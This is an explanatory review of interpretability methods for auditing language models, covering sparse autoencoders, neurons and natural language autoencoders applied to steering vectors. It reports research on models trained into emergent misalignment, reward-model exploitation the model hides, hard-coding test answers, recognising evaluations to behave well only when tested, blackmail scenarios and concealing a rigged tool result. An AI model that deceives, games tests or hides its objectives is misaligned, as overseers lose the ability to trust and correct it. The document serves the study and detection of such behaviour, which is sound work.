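| Explain a steering vector | Feature differences between the contrastive pairs, checked by steering | Candidate names for the vector's parts |
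| Discover an unexpected behaviour | Reading the model's replies and its most active SAE features | Leads that do not require labelled examples |

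## Finding behaviours nobody specified in advance

Contrastive pairs can reveal only behaviours that somebody has already thought of. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) and the model starts to praise itself. A vector for flattering the user may show no change.

With an SAE, which learns its features without labels, the developer can run the model before and after fine-tuning, rank all 65,536 features by how much their average strength changed, and read the names of those that changed most. Researchers call this model diffing. A feature for self-praise could rank near the top even though nobody was looking for one.

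### Concepts as inputs and as answers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs have a mixed record because some tasks start from a known concept and others require finding one. SAEs do worse than simpler methods when the researcher supplies the concept, as in detecting texts about dogs or making a model more sycophantic, but they do well when the task is to find it, as in learning what makes people click on a news headline. To study headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of them, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

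An unreliable feature also does less harm in a search than in detection. Suppose a feature for questions is active on only 60 per cent of the headlines that contain one. A researcher who used it to detect questions would miss the other 40 per cent. In a search, the feature only has to suggest the idea of questions, because the researcher can then label every headline directly and check whether questions attract more clicks.

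Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His DeepMind team had given SAE research a lower priority, but he still calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of the results were in, so we should expect the distinction to fit those results. The failures they discuss are also comparisons with strong baselines. A search for unknown concepts needs a strong baseline too, and the obvious one is a language model that reads the texts and lists the concepts it finds.

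In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared replies from different chat models. They passed the replies through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features of a published SAE were active on each one. This method found larger differences than language models, which cost two to eight times as much to use. For example, it showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

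*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved the language-model method, which shrank the SAE method's advantage. The two methods' hypotheses were then about equally accurate on new replies, but the SAE method's were narrower. For example, when a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language-model method reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that one fine-tuned model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

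Developers trained one model to assume its users were women, but both methods missed this because the assumption rarely showed in the model's replies. An SAE applied to that model's own activations might have found it. The case for using SAEs to discover behaviours is therefore strongest when the behaviour leaves little trace in the text.

### The toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed inside these models, they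 followed four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.
2. They ran the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions on 44 questions, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They then tuned the strength for each of these, allowing at most 10 per cent of replies to be incoherent, and kept ten.
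4. They read the text that activated those ten.

The feature that caused the most misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without scruples. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other nine features were about sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. A researcher listing in advance the traits that might explain the malicious answers could easily have left out satire.

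They also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona feature. When they steered the original model with this feature, it predicted all the incorrect datasets better and almost all the correct ones worse. Strengthening the persona is therefore one way for a model to fit its training data, and the malicious answers elsewhere could be a side effect. This is good evidence that training would favour the feature, though it doesn't show how the weights came to activate it. The persona also explains only part of the behaviour. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, while steering with a sarcasm feature did.

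In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It also weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. A ranking of increases alone, like OpenAI's, would miss these decreases. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

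#### How much did the SAE discover?

Wang and colleagues already knew that the models were misaligned, and the 44 questions came from earlier work on the same behaviour. To see how much this had helped, they repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The table shows the four features that steered most strongly and the two that dropped out of the top 1,000:

| Feature | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
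|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

Someone who didn't already know that anything was wrong would still have come across the toxic persona by reading the first hundred names. But they would have had to pick it out from the other 99, and the steering test in the third step requires a behaviour to measure. Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively straightforward audit, because the misbehaviour was obvious and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

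The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its strength rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misaligned answers began to appear only when the share of bad examples reached a level between 25 and 75 per cent. But the persona was already known by the time of this test, and a probe for it might have worked as well.

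### Starting from a named trait

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a trait chosen in advance. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait, such as "malicious". An automated procedure produces activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the means of the two groups. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait, including when fine-tuning has introduced the trait by accident.

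Suppose fine-tuning on bad advice changes a model's average activation by (3, 2, 0), and the persona vector for malice is (1, 0, 0). The dot product is 3, so the model has moved 3 units towards malice. If (0, 1, 0) is the direction for sarcasm, the model has also moved 2 units towards sarcasm, but the developer will notice this only if they have made a sarcasm vector. Trait descriptions are easy to write, so a developer could make hundreds of these vectors and check them all, but the vectors would still cover only traits that a person or a language model had proposed.

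For emergent misalignment, a malice vector can show that fine-tuning moved the model in a malicious direction, and subtracting it can test whether the movement matters. But the vector can't show that the movement consists partly of a villain's voice and partly of satire, the same limitation the sycophancy vector had. The SAE comparison suggested such parts, and steering confirmed that each could produce misalignment, but the comparison could only suggest parts for which the SAE had features.

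A direction that researchers select because it is strong in misaligned models might describe a result of the training rather than a cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting its persona directions before training any misaligned model. OpenAI's SAE also predates the misaligned models, since it learned from the base model, but Wang and colleagues used the misaligned models to choose which of its features to study.

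### The auditing game

A better test of discovery is to hide a behaviour on purpose and see whether investigators find it. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chat model's replies during training, and to conceal what it was doing. The flaws included a supposed tendency to give higher scores to replies that recommended films. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

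SAEs helped with the investigation, but the SAE in that audit had an unusual advantage because it had been trained on the same synthetic documents that taught the model about the flaws. The auditors could also get information about the flaws without the SAE. It appeared in 1.2 per cent of samples when they made the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4 per cent when they had it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour.

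AI agents later replayed the game in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they may succeed less often on other models.

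Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, but the two sampling tricks revealed almost nothing about it. They then used a published SAE, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents, to examine the 20 strongest features at the token that marks the assistant's turn. One was active on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a film, adding a needless decimal place or urging the user to vote.

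An auditor would want this kind of connection, since nothing in the text links films with decimal places. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its label would not have revealed the objective. The researchers already knew the objective when they went through the list, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

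#### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* tests the same skill on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and deferring to users who are wrong. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most helpful additional tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied text openings, raised the rate to 58 per cent. SAE features gave little benefit overall.

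SAE features did help with one model, which had a hidden bias against regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts.

In another case, the SAE produced a good lead that the agent did not follow up. The model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, and one of the active features was about the input and output formats of such problems. The agent asked generic coding questions and never tested for cheating. A more capable investigator might get more from the same features, so the result partly reflects Claude Haiku 4.5's ability as an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues also needed several stages of filtering to make the SAE's output usable.

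### Audits of commercial models

AI companies publish reports called system cards when they release major models, and Anthropic's now include evidence from SAEs. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found the model became better at recognising evaluations during training. SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", also became active more often. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test.

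The increase in these features could mean that the model represents that it is being tested, or that it thinks more about safety in general. Steering is the stronger evidence. In Nanda's account, Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations. The researchers then subtracted the activations for a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from those for one like "you're in a test". Suppressing the resulting vector seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again. Hua also describes steering along the SAE features. The SAE therefore helped to document the problem, but once the researchers could name it, they could act on it using a simple contrast between prompts.

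For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrastive prompts to narrow the SAE features down to relevant groups. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a different filter that used gradients to estimate which features mattered causally. The summary lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels carry the usual risks of naming features from text.

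#### Averaging over a whole turn

These filters are necessary because an ordinary SAE produces far too much to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply has 25,000 feature activations, many of them for grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic described an experimental alternative, the turn-averaged SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in one message from the user or the assistant. The same reply then has only about 50 active features.

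The researchers trained both ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the features from the turn-averaged SAE with those from the ordinary one. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a message 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to pick the right message out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95 per cent with the ordinary one, whose features often correspond to specific phrases. Anthropic calls these results preliminary.

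Averaging suits behaviours that run through a whole reply, such as a flattering tone, but it could hide brief ones. If a model defers to the user on 5 tokens out of 500, with a strength of 10 on each, the average strength across the reply is 0.1.

### False leads and missing features

If one irrelevant feature in a thousand passes a test by luck, a search through 2.1 million features yields about 2,100 false leads. Steering reduces the problem, but ten out of 1,000 features will always rank as the most effective, even if none has a special connection with the behaviour. OpenAI's ten are more convincing because subtracting them also reduced misalignment in several models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* goes further by requiring a comparison with the same number of random directions.

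Training the SAE can also create differences. A crosscoder is an SAE variant trained on two models at once, and it gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature with a long direction in one model and a very short one in the other appears to belong only to the first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data, in which the researchers knew which features the two models shared. When the crosscoder had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, shared and exclusive features seemed to differ in how often they were active. The gap disappeared when it had 4,096 entries for 450 features.

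Failing to find an unexpected behaviour with an SAE is weak evidence that the model has none. OpenAI trained its SAE on the base model, assuming that the important concepts form before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning creates a new concept, that SAE may have no feature for it. One remedy, described by Barez and colleagues, is to continue training the SAE in stages on the fine-tuned model and its data, so that researchers can see which features change at each stage.

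Simpler searches may find the same thing. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose next-token scores differ most between two models, which can reveal the purpose of fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to it. In the OpenAI study, reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice sometimes called their new role "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. A reader of those transcripts could have arrived at the persona hypothesis without an SAE.

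Researchers can also look in the training data. In a study described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Minegishi and colleagues used a model's features to decide which fine-tuning examples to remove. This reduced misalignment more than removing examples at random, but only about as much as having a language model judge the examples. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also inspected training data to check explanations drawn from written descriptions of the model's activations.

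Someone who read 6,000 pieces of bad car advice would learn that the advice was bad, but probably not that a model trained on it would recommend robbing a bank. The features showed which of the model's existing concepts the advice had strengthened. Vetter and colleagues then used the features to search one million web documents from a public pre-training collection, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Without the features, they would have had little reason to look for stories about villains to explain the effects of bad advice.

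## Reading activations through neurons or written descriptions

Training an SAE is one way to find out which of a model's concepts make up a steering vector. Two alternatives became serious rivals in 2026. One uses the model's own neurons, which many researchers had given up on because so many of them looked polysemantic. The other trains a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

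### The case against superposition

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because they believed that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network stored the car feature across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. That would require some later neuron to respond to that particular combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata now reports that none does.

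InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers studied early on, also seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were easy to interpret too. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, the small versions should have had neurons that mixed unrelated things.

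Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins responding to things related to what it already responds to during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond also to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

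In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. By contrast, the rater in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study could form no hypothesis about a typical neuron in their one-layer model. Some of the difference probably comes from how jobs are counted, since a neuron like the one for "iy" can count as having one job with offshoots. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

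Even if this is right about neurons, directions in the residual stream may still overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because information in the residual stream has to be compressed much more. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons that all write to a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so their output directions have to overlap. These directions are also candidate components of a steering vector, which lies in the same space, and they are already in the model's weights.

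### What a neuron adds

Most labels for neurons, like those for SAE features, describe the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream:

contribution = activation × output vector

A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, so the neuron can only add or subtract the same direction, whatever made it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" both times, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. The neuron's automated label, which describes when it is active, does not include the name.

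To read the output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Neuronpedia credits to Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. Like the logit lens, it translates a direction into the tokens it promotes, but it also accounts for how the layers in between change the direction. Researchers measure how strongly the model's later activity responds to small changes in each entry of an activation, which gives a table of slopes called a Jacobian. They repeat this at many token positions and average the tables.

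Some positions give very noisy slopes. If three positions give slopes of 2, 3 and 100, the average is 35, which is not close to any of them. An improved version from Anthropic, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a table for each group, and combines the tables using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups.

The result is still a single table for each layer, so researchers can apply it directly to a steering vector. The vector's reading is the reading for the sycophantic activation minus the reading for the other activation, and a vector of zeros gives a reading of zero. The lens therefore avoids both faults that Mayne and colleagues found in SAE encoders. However, it describes an average effect that may not hold for a particular prompt, and deference may not correspond to any single token.

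Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than the claim that neurons are not polysemantic. The "John" neuron might still count as polysemantic under Barez and colleagues' definition, because it responds to two unrelated subjects and may well affect the answers to both. The lens could also miss a second concept that it cannot express in tokens.

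They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This matters for a steering vector from layer 13, which contains contributions from neurons in every earlier layer.

### A steering vector as a sum of neurons

The residual stream is a running total, so a difference-in-means vector splits exactly into the contributions that produced it:

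steering vector = sum over neurons of (average change in activation × output vector) + attention's contribution + difference between the input tokens

For example, if a neuron's activation averages 3 on sycophantic answers and 1 on the alternatives, its coefficient is the difference, 2. If its output vector is (0.5, 0), it contributes 2 × (0.5, 0) = (1, 0). A neuron that is less active on the sycophantic answers gets a negative coefficient. The sum over all neurons has no reconstruction error.

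But the sum is very long. The first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B have about 186,000 neurons, and attention's contribution needs a separate explanation. Some contributions will also cancel others. The sum covers only how earlier layers produced the vector. To find out how later layers use the vector, a researcher could trace its effects through later neurons with the gradient-based method that Arora and colleagues developed. This might help with the MLPs that Cheng and colleagues left largely unexplained in their study of refusal.

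### Do the neurons' descriptions hold up?

The next problem is naming the neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

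AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones a language model had guessed from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to undo.
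- A language model wrote new text to fit the description, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The second is more convincing because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But the descriptions work best for strong activations, and a steering vector may consist largely of small average changes in thousands of neurons. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

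The sparsity result has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number they had to keep rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. It also rose with size in the three other families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

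In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer on every token. An SAE typically uses 50 or 100 features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because the limit on the loss applies to all layers at once, whereas researchers usually test an SAE on one layer. Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse as SAE features when tracing circuits. The two results are compatible, because a model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict text in general and far fewer for one behaviour.

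The critics also point out that Tigges and colleagues left a shared expert untouched, although it processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The critics have not yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

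In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) stresses that one purpose of interpretability is to predict what models do in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text could fail on unusual prompts, so descriptions need testing on both.

### Neurons against trained tools

The companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a context-dependent steering vector. The text determines when and how strongly the model adds the neuron's direction. To choose neurons for particular tasks, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to go through the neurons' labels, the passages that activated them most strongly, and their Jacobian lens readings.

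The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. So neurons share SAE features' weakness in detection, but they need no training.

Neurons have a clearer advantage when comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position, so neuron 2,760 in one model has an obvious counterpart in the other. SAEs and crosscoders can miss or distort differences between the two models. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models with hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and traits acquired from seemingly unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, which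 is consistent with OpenAI's finding that training on bad advice strengthened an existing persona.

Neurons and SAE features may also differ less than the debate suggests. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found that SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons. If that holds widely, training an SAE uses a lot of compute to recover directions already in the model's weights.

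### Natural language autoencoders

Neurons and SAE features both give a researcher a list of parts to name. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with a few paragraphs of English. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

1. The researcher records an activation at one layer and scales it to length 1.
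2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation itself, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's vector in the prompt. The verbalizer writes a description of less than 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description. It has only the layers up to the one under study, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
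4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the guess and the original.

The reconstructor is trained by gradient descent on the error. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a discrete choice of words. If one description leads to an error of 0.3 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

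At first, copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the system explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80 per cent.

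The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not descriptions that are true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, such as one that stores information in the order of the sentences. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

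The descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

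#### Using descriptions on a steering vector

A natural language autoencoder learns from ordinary activations, so feeding it a steering vector would probably be a mistake, as it is with an SAE. It would be safer to have it describe the two activations in each contrastive pair separately, then look for differences that recur across pairs.

Researchers can also turn descriptions into steering vectors. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of the activation at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions to the reconstructor and steered with the difference between its outputs. The steering succeeded about half the time, usually giving a line that ended in "mouse" or "house".

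That vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse", but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for an odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't mention a new number.

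A researcher could use the same technique to break the sycophancy vector into components. Changing "the assistant is candid" to "the assistant flatters the user" in many descriptions would give a vector for flattery, and a similar edit would give one for deference. The researcher would first need to test these vectors by steering with them. Their cosine similarities with the sycophancy vector would then suggest how much flattery and deference it contains.

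The descriptions can also track what steering does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 with vectors computed from prompts that did or did not tell the model it was being tested. Adding the vectors made the descriptions mention evaluation more often on all six tests, and subtracting them made the descriptions mention it less often, even on tests where the model never wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated. Reading such descriptions while steering with the happiness vector might have revealed a growing willingness to comply.

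#### The auditing game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Earlier auditors had used an SAE trained on the same synthetic documents as the model. This time, neither the SAE nor the natural language autoencoder was trained on those documents. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

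Agents given written descriptions could succeed without access to the model's training data, but SAE features did not reliably help in any setting. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The written descriptions sometimes mentioned the fictional Oxford study in which the model had read about the flaws.

However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of that study. A description that mentions Oxford might come partly from those weights and not from the activation. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a particular vector contains, but hardly at all to an auditor, because either source leads to the hidden objective.

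The advantage had other limits. Descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found. They also didn't help agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training. That text contained the synthetic documents, and the agents found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents that could search the data from every stage did win more often with descriptions, perhaps because they looked mainly in the data from the later stages. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued.

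#### Fluent but false

Written descriptions often contain false claims. For example, the verbalizer's description for a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text did not mention. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject, and claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

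Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more. The effect of deletion is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Both findings come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. It is an open question whether they also hold for claims such as "the model is deferring to the user", which cannot be checked this way.

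Descriptions can also leave things out. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned a suspicion of being tested less often than the model's written reasoning did. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion could leave it out.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

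Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its main goal of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

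One reason is that models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without written reasoning. The team also has to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, which often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Two months earlier, Cammarata was much more hopeful about understanding whole networks. A researcher with a steering vector doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because explaining one vector doesn't require a complete account of the model.

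### Noticing a wrong answer

SAE features, neurons and written descriptions differ in what they treat as a part of the vector, and in how easily a researcher can catch a mistake:

| | SAE features | Neurons | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A learned direction | A neuron's fixed output vector | A claim in a paragraph |
| Training needed | An SAE for each layer | None, apart from labelling | Two copies of the language model for each layer |
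| Signs of a mistake | Large errors, different features from another seed, or a failed steering test | Ablation or newly written text does not have the predicted effect | The claim contradicts the text, appears at only one token, or fails a steering test |

A missing feature is the hardest SAE mistake to notice, though the average error within the contrastive pairs shows how much of the vector the features leave unexplained. The sum over neurons is complete except that it doesn't break down attention, so the main risk is a wrong or incomplete label. A written description can leave out things that are in the activation and include things that aren't, and these errors read as fluently as the rest of the text.

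For that reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and deception appeared in them only at the answer. An attribution graph then showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and that the model drew on these more strongly than on the tool's result.
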